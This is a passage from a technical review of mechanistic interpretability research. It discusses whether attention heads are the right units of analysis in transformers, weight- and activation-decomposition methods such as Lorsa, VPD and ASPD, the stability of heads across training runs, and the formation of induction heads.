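The published results already include part of the first row. When Chen and colleagues removed circuit A, the model's accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. If B were a separate mechanism at work in the model, we might expect it to have kept performing the task. Both circuits may depend on the 96 shared edges, which were removed with A, or the rest of the damaged model may have interfered with B. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the model. Restoring only the shared edges would show whether their loss caused the drop in accuracy.

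The copying circuits behaved similarly. Removing one reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases, and to less than half a per cent in the others. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band typically had under 40 per cent of their edges in common, so removing one left much of the other in place, but what remained couldn't do the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between a search that gives unstable results, a single computation that several small subgraphs can reproduce, and a model with several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two, but they say that only ablating several circuits together could provide specific evidence for the third.

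For copying, the evidence suggests that the different circuits are samples of one mechanism. They have a common core that contains the expected heads, and their other edges are largely interchangeable. For completing names, the evidence is less clear. The circuits' edges overlap strikingly little, but the circuits share many components, and removing either circuit breaks the model. The three-edge circuit also raises the possibility, which neither reading allows for, that some stand-alone circuits do the task only because the rest of the model has been switched off.

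Even if the model contained two separate mechanisms, both might run the same algorithm. For example, it could have two pairs of heads, each with a previous-token head and an induction head, and either pair could continue a repeated sequence alone. To show that the algorithms differ, researchers would have to specify what information each circuit uses and change that information in one circuit at a time. In the name task, they could reverse the signal for the repeated name's position in circuit A while leaving the signal for the word itself unchanged, then do the same in circuit B. If only one circuit switched its answer, the two would be using different information to choose the name.

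## Dividing the network into units other than heads and neurons

The tests in the previous sections mostly treat each attention head as one component. But engineers fix the number of heads before training starts, and nothing forces training to give each head a separate function. It is hard to check whether this happens in a language model because nobody knows in advance what the functions are. A head with a confusing attention pattern might have several functions, or it might perform part of a function shared with other heads. Researchers have therefore studied networks trained on tasks they designed, and have looked for better ways to divide up real models.

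### When the right answer is known

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) trains transformers on sequences produced by several independent hidden processes, called factors. To predict the next token, the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each factor. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on similar data learn to keep these estimates in perpendicular subspaces of their activations, although the subspaces overlap almost completely at the start of training. We might therefore expect each factor to get its own heads too.

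It often doesn't, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs. If $P_f$ picks out the subspace for factor $f$, the layer has to satisfy

$$P_f \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_j = \text{the required update for } f$$

and many different sets of heads can do so. Suppose a layer has two heads and tracks two factors, X and Y. The update for X needs 0.5 times the signal from the previous token and −0.5 times the signal from the token before that. For Y, the two multipliers are 0.45 and 0.55. Both of these layers produce exactly the right totals:

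| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head A's attention to the previous token and the one before | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| Head B's attention to the same tokens | 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| What A and B multiply X's signal by | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −1 |
| What A and B multiply Y's signal by | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In layer 1, head A is a typical previous-token head. In layer 2, neither head's attention pattern resembles the one X or Y requires, but the layer computes the same thing.

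The trained networks fell into three regimes. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with other heads to handle one factor, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the number of heads, how training went, and the spectrum of the hidden processes, which determines how the influence of older tokens fades or alternates. The table shows why the spectrum might matter. Attention weights are never negative, so a single head that multiplies X's signal by one fixed number can't add the signal from one token and subtract it from another.

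Theoretical work gives other reasons why heads might specialise or fail to. According to *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026), one head followed by a linear classifier can easily find either the minimum or the maximum of a list, but it can't support both tasks at once unless its value vectors or its numerical precision grow with the size of the problem. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which the heads start unspecialised and then align with different signals one after another.

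When single attention maps are unreadable, *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* recovers the computation with a quantity called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention weights with what the OV circuits do to each factor. In the simple case in the table, where head $h$ multiplies the signal for factor $f$ by a number $g^h_f$, we can write the idea as

$$E^f_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, g^h_f$$

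For X this gives 0.5 and −0.5 in both layers, which is the part of the computation that the task fixes.

Calculating this quantity requires knowing which subspace belongs to which factor. Researchers know this for data they generated themselves, but not for a language model. So the study shows that a head *can* be the wrong unit, but not how often this happens in models trained on text.

### Two heads that share a problem

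Attention-head superposition is the idea that a layer can perform more separate attention operations than it has heads, by spreading the operations over shared heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a constructed example from Anthropic in which five operations share two heads.

It isn't always clear that such examples count as attention head superposition. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a one-layer model receives two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and must produce an output that depends on both. One of its two heads attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head follows the reverse order (1, 4, 3, 2).

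Suppose the pair is 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it does only when the pair has no 2, so it raises the outputs for 3 with 1, 3 with 3, and 3 with 4. The second head attends to 4, which it does only when the pair has no 1, so it raises the outputs for 4 with 2, 4 with 3, and 4 with 4. Only the output for 3 and 4 gets a contribution from both heads. Each head's output therefore depends partly on tokens it didn't attend to, and a label such as "copies information about 3" would leave this out.

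A commenter pointed out that one head with at least four dimensions could solve the whole task, so the model wasn't fitting more operations into its heads than they could hold. One of the researchers agreed that shared work and interference are not enough for "true" superposition. Two heads with one dimension each also solved the task perfectly, which is a better case for superposition. But the model used its two-head method even when the heads had more dimensions than they needed, so a function can be spread over several heads without a shortage of space.

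Conversely, a single head can have several functions. Janiak and colleagues described a polysemantic head in 2023, and Luger and colleagues think a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has three functions. Researchers need a way to divide such heads.

### Directions inside a head

A standard way to split a matrix is singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

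Each piece is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, $v_k$, and writes one direction, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. For each head in GPT-2 small, the QK matrix has 64 pieces and the OV matrix has 65 once biases are included.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split all the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small in this way. They gave each piece a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few pieces as possible. For the OV and MLP matrices, the masked-out part received activations from a corrupted prompt.

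| Task | Pieces removed | Predictions that matched the full model's | Accuracy, masked and full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing names | 91.3% | 77% | 70% and 79% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 86% | 75% and 77% |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 33% | not reported |

These results are impressive for the pronoun task but less so for the others. A mismatch on Greater-Than needn't be a mistake, since many numbers are correct, but pieces that usually give a different answer from the full model don't reproduce it very closely. The chosen pieces did much better than the strongest pieces or random ones. In the name-completion task, they were concentrated in the heads that earlier work had found.

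Ahmad and colleagues then looked inside head 6 in layer 9, one of the name movers. One direction separated names (an average of +3.5) from words for actions (−4.4). Another responded to names, usually more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token of the text as to any other. They conclude that the head performs several independent computations, but the first two directions could easily be parts of a single computation that finds names. They based their descriptions on what the directions respond to, and they acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes.

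There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that these pieces are the head's real functions. Suppose a head has two jobs. When it reads direction $a$ ("opening bracket"), it writes $c$ ("a bracket is open"), and when it reads $b$ ("month"), it writes $d$ ("a date has begun"). If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, $c$ and $d$ are too, and all four have length 1, then

$$W = c\,a^\top + d\,b^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d)(a+b)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(c-d)(a-b)^\top$$

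Both ways of writing $W$ are valid singular value decompositions, but only the left-hand one separates brackets from months, and the matrix itself provides no basis for choosing it. If the jobs differ in strength, the decomposition is unique, but its pieces must still be perpendicular, even if the jobs are not.

It also can't give more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a 64-dimensional head can recognise more than 64 things if few of them occur at once. Some of the head's functions would then have to share pieces.

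### Thousands of small heads

To allow for more functions than dimensions, researchers can train a large dictionary of units, of which only a few are active at a time. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the outputs of attention layers. As He and colleagues explain, each feature's activation splits into contributions from every head and every position that the heads attend to:

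$$f_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} w_f \cdot o^h_{ij}$$

Here $w_f$ is the direction that detects the feature, and $o^h_{ij}$ is what head $h$ brings to position $i$ from position $j$. Some features got their activation from several heads together, as we would expect if one function is spread across heads. The sum shows where the information came from, but not why those heads attended there.

He and colleagues tried to include the attention as well. Their method, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the output of an ordinary attention layer. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction:

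$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{out}_i = z_i\, w_o$$

Only the small heads with the largest $z$ contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced the 32 original heads in each layer, with 128 active per token.

The small heads included versions of many familiar ones, such as induction heads, name movers, successor heads and copy-suppressing heads. They were usually more specific than the originals. For example, one small head in Pythia did induction only for the word "you", and its function was split almost equally between two of the model's original induction heads. About a quarter of the small heads had functions spread over several original heads.

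An example from Llama shows how narrow units can work together. When the model is given "36+62=", three small heads carry information about the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way. None of these small heads stores the number 36, so "the head that copies the first number" would be a poor description of any of them.

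The small heads are easier to interpret than most ordinary heads, but they are less independent than they look because groups of 64 or 128 share one QK circuit. He and colleagues kept these circuits at their original size because shrinking them made the results much worse. Most of the small heads were never active. He and colleagues also looked for pairs in which one small head helps determine where a later one attends, but found none. This is a serious gap for this report's question because the explanation of induction depends on such a pair. Lorsa gives finer labels for what attention moves, but doesn't yet show how the steps of the algorithm fit together.

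### The shortest description for each input

Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights, whereas sparse autoencoders and Lorsa build a substitute for part of the network and interpret that. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the minimum description length principle, under which the best account of some data is the shortest one. They propose that a network's mechanisms are the components that give the shortest description of what the network uses on each input.

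A component here is a full set of weights for the network, most of them possibly zero, so it can span several heads or layers. If $\theta^*$ stands for the network's weights and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ for the components, the method has three aims:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the original weights, so $\sum_c P_c \approx \theta^*$. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, which only has to reproduce the model's behaviour.
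- **Few active:** on each input, the method estimates how much each component matters, runs the network with only the top few, and trains them to give the same output as the whole network.
- **Simple:** each active component should have as low a total rank as possible across its weight matrices. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so training uses a smoother measure that also favours low rank.

The choice of decomposition depends on these aims. In the example of the head that handles brackets and months, we assume that each input contains either a bracket or a month, never both, and that the two are equally common.

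| How we divide $W$ | Components needed per input | Active rank | Bits needed to name them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it whole | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Brackets and months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The two mixed pieces, $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Splitting the head by job halves the active rank, and specifying which job is in use takes only one bit. In a matrix the size of GPT-2 small's, a rank-one piece consists of two vectors with 768 numbers each, so leaving one out saves far more than one bit. Splitting the head into the mixed pieces saves nothing, because a bracket has a component along both $a+b$ and $a-b$ and therefore needs both pieces. The criterion therefore identifies the division that singular value decomposition couldn't, by using information about when the head does each job.

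If every input contained both a bracket and a month, all three rows would have an active rank of 2, and the criterion would not favor separating the jobs. In an online discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' later work, one participant doubted whether the method could currently separate two circuits that are always active. The division the method finds depends on the set of inputs, much as what counts as a mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained.

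Braun and colleagues tested their method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. In all three, the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

### From toy networks to language models

The original method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced both problems, but still applied the method only to small networks. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues used a version called VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one pieces. About 10,000 of these pieces were in use overall, with an average of 205 in use at each token.

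VPD's main addition is a stricter test of whether a piece is unused. A second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each token. VPD then multiplies the piece by a number $m$ between $g$ and 1, and the model's predictions should hardly change. It chooses some of these numbers at random and others with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so VPD counts both as in use.

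The results help in judging labels like "previous-token head". An ordinary analysis would give that label to head 1 in layer 1, which attends most to the previous token. But one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, produce this pattern in several heads at once. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, though the evidence is weak. So head 1 is the clearest case of an operation that much of the layer shares. It also does other things, since only about 60 per cent of its attention goes to the previous token. Another pair of pieces makes it and other heads attend to punctuation and line breaks.

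Other operations fit the boundaries between heads better. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mostly when "it" or "there" comes before them. It lies mainly in head 3, with a smaller part in head 5, so assigning this operation to head 3 would be a reasonable approximation. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that the piece responds too broadly, and can attend from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

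The decomposition as a whole is much less accurate than these examples suggest. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all its pieces switched on, but 3.02 with only the pieces whose importance was above 0.5, a level the original had reached after 8 per cent of its training compute. A bigger problem is that an adversary can search for a damaging combination of supposedly unused pieces. It changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they still think their decomposition should be more robust.

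*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies weight decomposition to the largest models so far. Its method, ASPD, ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the model's activations, in the manner of a sparse autoencoder. ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD evaluates its pieces by the model's final predictions. The paper decomposes all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small but only one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, so nobody has yet decomposed a whole model with billions of parameters.

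To check whether the pieces were meaningful, the researchers showed a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one example from another piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also removed pieces from Qwen's weights to change a chosen feature, and compared the effect on that feature with the effect on other features. The ratio of the two effects was 6.7 times as large for ASPD's pieces as for random ones, and 0.9 times as large for VPD's. ASPD clearly does better on these tests of specificity.

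Cao and colleagues used ASPD on the circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small. They split head 5 in layer 5, an induction head, and found a query piece that responds to names and a key piece that responds to tokens following names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. They also traced connections from this head and a duplicate-token head to one of the S-inhibition heads, consistent with the known circuit. But induction requires the head to find the token after a particular name, such as *John*, and the pair responds only to names in general, so the decomposition missed the part of the matching operation that distinguishes one name from another.

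### Features that split as the dictionary grows

Larger dictionaries often give narrower units. A feature for punctuation might split into one for commas and one for full stops, and the comma feature might split again to give one for commas in legal documents. Researchers call this feature splitting. It makes it hard to say that the units from any one size of dictionary are the network's real parts. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate unit for every training example, which would record the data without explaining how the network processes it.

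The standard account of an induction head is powerful because the same operation copies any token, including invented words. If we replace that account with thousands of small heads that each copy one word, every label may be correct, but we lose the general rule and can't predict what happens with a new word. A small head for induction on "you" may be an early stage of this splitting.

Description length alone doesn't solve the problem. If we count only the components active on each input, a separate low-rank component for every training example could look like an excellent description, because naming one of a million examples takes only about 20 bits. We could even add a leftover component to make the sum equal the original weights, and call it inactive on every input.

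VPD rules this out by requiring that the predictions stay the same when unused pieces are partly or fully present. Suppose two full-strength copies do the bracket job, one for legal documents and one for recipes. On a legal document, the legal copy alone gives the right output. Adding the recipe copy doubles that output, so the two copies fail the test.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD's result depends on how many pieces it has available by running it with half, one, two and four times the original number. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time, with about the same accuracy and sparsity. They compared it with transcoders, dictionaries trained to imitate MLP blocks, which used almost every unit they were given at both 4,000 and 32,000 units. This is good evidence that VPD's result doesn't depend much on the size of its dictionary. But every run used the same kinds of penalty,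 so the stable number could be due to those penalties as much as to the network.

ASPD may be more prone to splitting than VPD. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's ablation requirement because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests, and their activation features come from a kind of dictionary that tends to split features. ASPD's pieces are easier to read than VPD's in larger models, but Cao and colleagues didn't report how the pieces change as the dictionary grows, so we know less about whether they would stay the same.

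### What each method counts as simple

Every one of these methods looks for simple units, and each has its own definition of simplicity:

| Method | What it favours |
| --- | --- |
| Singular directions | Few perpendicular directions |
| Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs | Few output features active per token |
| Lorsa | Few small heads per token, each writing one direction |
| VPD | Few rank-one pieces of the weights needed per token |
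| ASPD | Few rank-one pieces per token, each tied to an activation feature |

The definition can decide the answer before anyone looks at the network. Anthropic considered a penalty for training replacement heads that makes this easy to see. Let $n_{QK}$ and $n_{OV}$ be the nuclear norms of a head's two circuits, meaning the sums of their singular values. The cost of a head is

$$(n_{QK}\, n_{OV})^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

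If two independent operations each have both norms equal to 1, putting them in separate heads gives a total penalty of 2. Putting them in one head makes both norms 2 and the penalty $4^\beta$, so splitting them gives a lower penalty whenever $\beta$ is above ½. If four different matches in the QK circuit all lead to the same output, one head has a penalty of $4^\beta$. Four separate heads have a total penalty of 4 if each needs its own copy of the output, so a single head gives a lower penalty whenever $\beta$ is below 1.

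Both results seem sensible, and Anthropic chose the penalty because it had properties like these. But when a method uses this penalty, a conclusion that the model's operations are separate depends partly on the choice of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.4, for example, the two independent operations would stay in one head.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work. They want a short description of the computation, and describing few weights is only a proxy for that. A rank-one piece can still perform two functions. They saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where a piece seemed to do one thing for strongly positive inputs and another for strongly negative ones. They added a penalty on frequently used pieces to encourage such pieces to split, but say that they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece is.

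A transformer might also have no short description. A commenter on the announcement of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper objected that transformers don't seem very sparse, but allowed that small ones might still have sparse explanations. If a model uses every part a little on each input, a method that requires few active units will either fit it badly or impose a structure that isn't there. For MLP blocks, the neuron studies of 2026 suggest that neurons may already have been good enough units.

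We can test a unit in ways that played no part in finding it, so these choices don't make the units arbitrary. Removing VPD's query piece changed attention to recent tokens in several heads, as expected from its description, even though the piece wasn't trained to have that effect. By contrast, the loss with few active pieces mostly measures how well training met its own objective. We could also test the new units independently for near-decomposability by measuring whether they interact less with one another than heads do.

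Researchers can also build a model for which the assumption of simplicity is true. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) takes this approach. Most of the model's weights are zero, so each component has few connections and a circuit can be small enough to read. The drawback is that a model of a given size has less capacity to learn from its data, because it has fewer connections to use. Its circuits may also differ from those in an ordinary model. A clear circuit for closing brackets in a weight-sparse transformer, for example, shows one way a transformer can do the task and gives researchers a hypothesis to test in ordinary models.

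## Comparing heads and circuits across training runs

Another way to test a label is to retrain the model from different random starting weights and see whether a head with the same function appears. If researchers find a name mover head in both models, they have evidence that no experiment on the first model alone could provide. Among hundreds of heads, some will fit a label by accident, but an accident of one training run shouldn't turn up in the next.

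Recurrence across training runs supports a label only if the label could have failed to recur. Every model that completes names has some head that raises the logit of the right name more than the other heads do, so the label "the head that raises the right name" will fit a head in every such model. A label that specifies how the head finds the name could fail to recur, because another model might use a different method.

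### Why head numbers don't carry over

An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 8 in a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes. The 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small can be arranged in about 479 million equivalent orders, so nothing leads training to put a function in head 3 in particular. The order of layers does matter, because later layers can use the output of earlier ones.

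Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of a researcher who finds two heads that track noun phrases, numbers 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model. There is basically no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do this in a retrained copy. So which part of the finding could carry over? Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes on which components of two models might correspond:

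| Axis | What the two components share | The case of induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | They meet the same functional definition | Researchers find them in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | They form after a few billion tokens |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | They tend to have similar relative depths |
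| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | They read from previous-token heads |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region or geometric arrangement, for instance among the weights | Trott knows of no test |

Trott treats only the functional axis as necessary and the others as grounds for more confidence. But the axes aren't always independent. An induction head, on the mechanistic definition, has to read from an earlier head, so finding that it does so in every model doesn't justify more confidence.

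### Heads that attend one token back

Trott tried the scheme on heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions trained from different random seeds. Trott ran 16 checkpoints of each version on ten English stories. A head's score was the share of its attention that went to the previous token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

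In all four model sizes, the top head score began to rise at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in that score. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

Trott describes the timing of the heads' appearance as systematic, but not their location. In the 14M model, the heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement in layer between model sizes.

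The agreement on timing is impressive, but only four of the checkpoints come after step 1,000, so the later part of the curve is coarse. Trott also measured only attention and points out that this doesn't establish a function. We therefore know that an attention pattern recurred, but not whether later heads used it the same way in each run.

### How closely heads match between runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads, not just one kind. They trained 1,210 models of 26 designs, with 2 to 12 layers. They trained each design 50 times, changing only the random seed, except for the two versions of GPT-2 small, which they trained five times each.

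They compared attention patterns because these have the same meaning in every model: the entry for tokens 7 and 3 is always the attention from token 7 to token 3. The coordinates of the residual stream have no such shared meaning. To score head $i$ in run $m$, they:

1. ran both models on 100 prompts and calculated the cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and that of each head in the same layer of another run $n$;
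2. averaged the similarity over the prompts and kept the best match;
3. averaged the best matches over all the other runs.

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\; \max_j\; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(A^m_i(p),\, A^n_j(p)\right)$$

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head with an identical pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Scores fell further in the middle layers of deeper models. Letting heads match those in other layers raised the scores only slightly.

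Part of this difference could come from how similar the heads within a layer are. Bali and colleagues found that they are much more alike in early and late layers than in middle ones. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will easily match one in another run, even if the heads don't have the same roles in both runs. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that middle-layer heads vary between runs than that early-layer heads keep the same functions.

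Scores also fell sharply as prompts got longer, from 5 tokens to 50. Part of this drop comes from how cosine similarity is calculated. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token agree only at the first two positions, where both must attend to the first token. Their cosine similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is therefore $2/n$, which is 0.4 for five tokens and 0.04 for fifty, although the heads follow the same two rules in both cases.

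Bali and colleagues tested whether the heads that vary between runs matter. They set each head to zero, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated the damage with the head's stability, separately for each layer. The correlations became more negative in deeper layers, where less stable heads tended to be more important. If this holds up, it will be harder to find the same important heads in every model. But the correlations were small and noisy, each involved only 8 to 16 heads, and ablating a single head can understate its importance because of self-repair.

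Weight decay has a clearer effect. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues retrained every design with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. This made heads considerably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, and it hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Whether a head recurs across training runs therefore depends partly on the choice of optimiser.

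The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used a different similarity score for the residual stream, one that ignores rotations, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the result is what we would expect if training constrains the sum of the heads' outputs more than each head's contribution.

### The same algorithm in different heads

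Perhaps the algorithm recurs even if heads vary this much. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks, including completing names and Greater-Than.

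The kinds of head that these tasks need appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged in most of the models soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was starting to perform it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

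To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the name circuit: from the name movers and copy-suppressing heads to the output, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads. For each link they used path patching to calculate

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could act at that point}}$$

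The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the link to the output. They stayed stable once the circuit formed, even while heads changed roles, and were also high in the larger models.

This is good evidence that the circuit's organisation lasts longer than the heads in it. It's weaker evidence for a single algorithm, because the shares show which kinds of head act on which, but not all the information they pass on. The circuits also differed between models. The 160M model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while those of the larger models did. Copy suppression helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small it lowers the right name's score.

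The heads that do induction also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compared the induction heads present when induction first appeared with those present at the end of training, in three models with about a billion active parameters. Of all the heads in the two sets, only about a third were in both.

Whether a head still mattered for induction after it stopped showing the induction pattern depended on what it did next. In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads turned into attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token. Removing them lowered induction accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. Heads that switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token still mattered for induction, but this happened only in OLMoE. Each model comes from a single training run, so particular heads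 could easily change in different ways in another run.

### When induction heads form

These histories can also suggest why a component exists. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same window in which models with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using context. Before the window, token 500 of a text was less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) easier to predict than token 50, and by the end this gap had grown to about 0.4 nats.

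The models' new mistakes also fit this explanation. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when it was repeated, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and they grade each one by type of model. Three of them rely on timing or on changing the model:

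| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads and the gain appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |

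The other three arguments draw on examples of heads that match more loosely, how the mechanism might generalise, and smooth trends from small to large models.

In the second experiment, they let each head mix the key at position $j$ with the one before it:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing lets a head match the current token against the predecessor of another token without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show no sudden gain, showed one, and deeper models showed theirs earlier. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence of timing, although the change would also help any other mechanism that needs information about pairs of neighbouring tokens.

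In large models, the timing evidence has a confound, which Olsson and colleagues point out. The models might be learning to combine layers in general at that point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Later work found that function-vector heads matter more for learning tasks from examples, which is another reason not to credit induction heads with everything that follows.

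### What has to go right

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training. They trained two-layer models without MLP blocks on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. At first it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

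To find the cause of the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues supplied parts of the computation ready-made from the start of training, which they call clamping:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a faster drop |
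| The previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smoothly |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that three sub-steps have to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying the label. None of them has to be finished before the others can start, but each is of little use while the others are poor. A simplified version of their toy model shows why this causes a plateau. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure progress on the three steps, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then improves $a$ at the rate

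$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three are at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. Setting $b$ and $c$ to their final value of 1 raises the rate to 0.9, about ninety times as fast.

The sub-steps also explained changes in timing. Using more image classes delayed matching but not copying, and using more labels delayed copying but not matching. This is a demanding test of the decomposition, because Singh and colleagues identified the three sub-steps without varying the data.

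The same experiments suggest why heads vary between runs. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. When Singh and colleagues retrained the model with only one of these heads switched on, it learned the task with any of them, but more slowly with some than with others. The head with which it learned fastest was also the strongest induction head in the full model. They suggest that the head that reduces the loss fastest becomes the strongest, and different starting weights could easily change which head that is.

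### Sorting heads by how they develop

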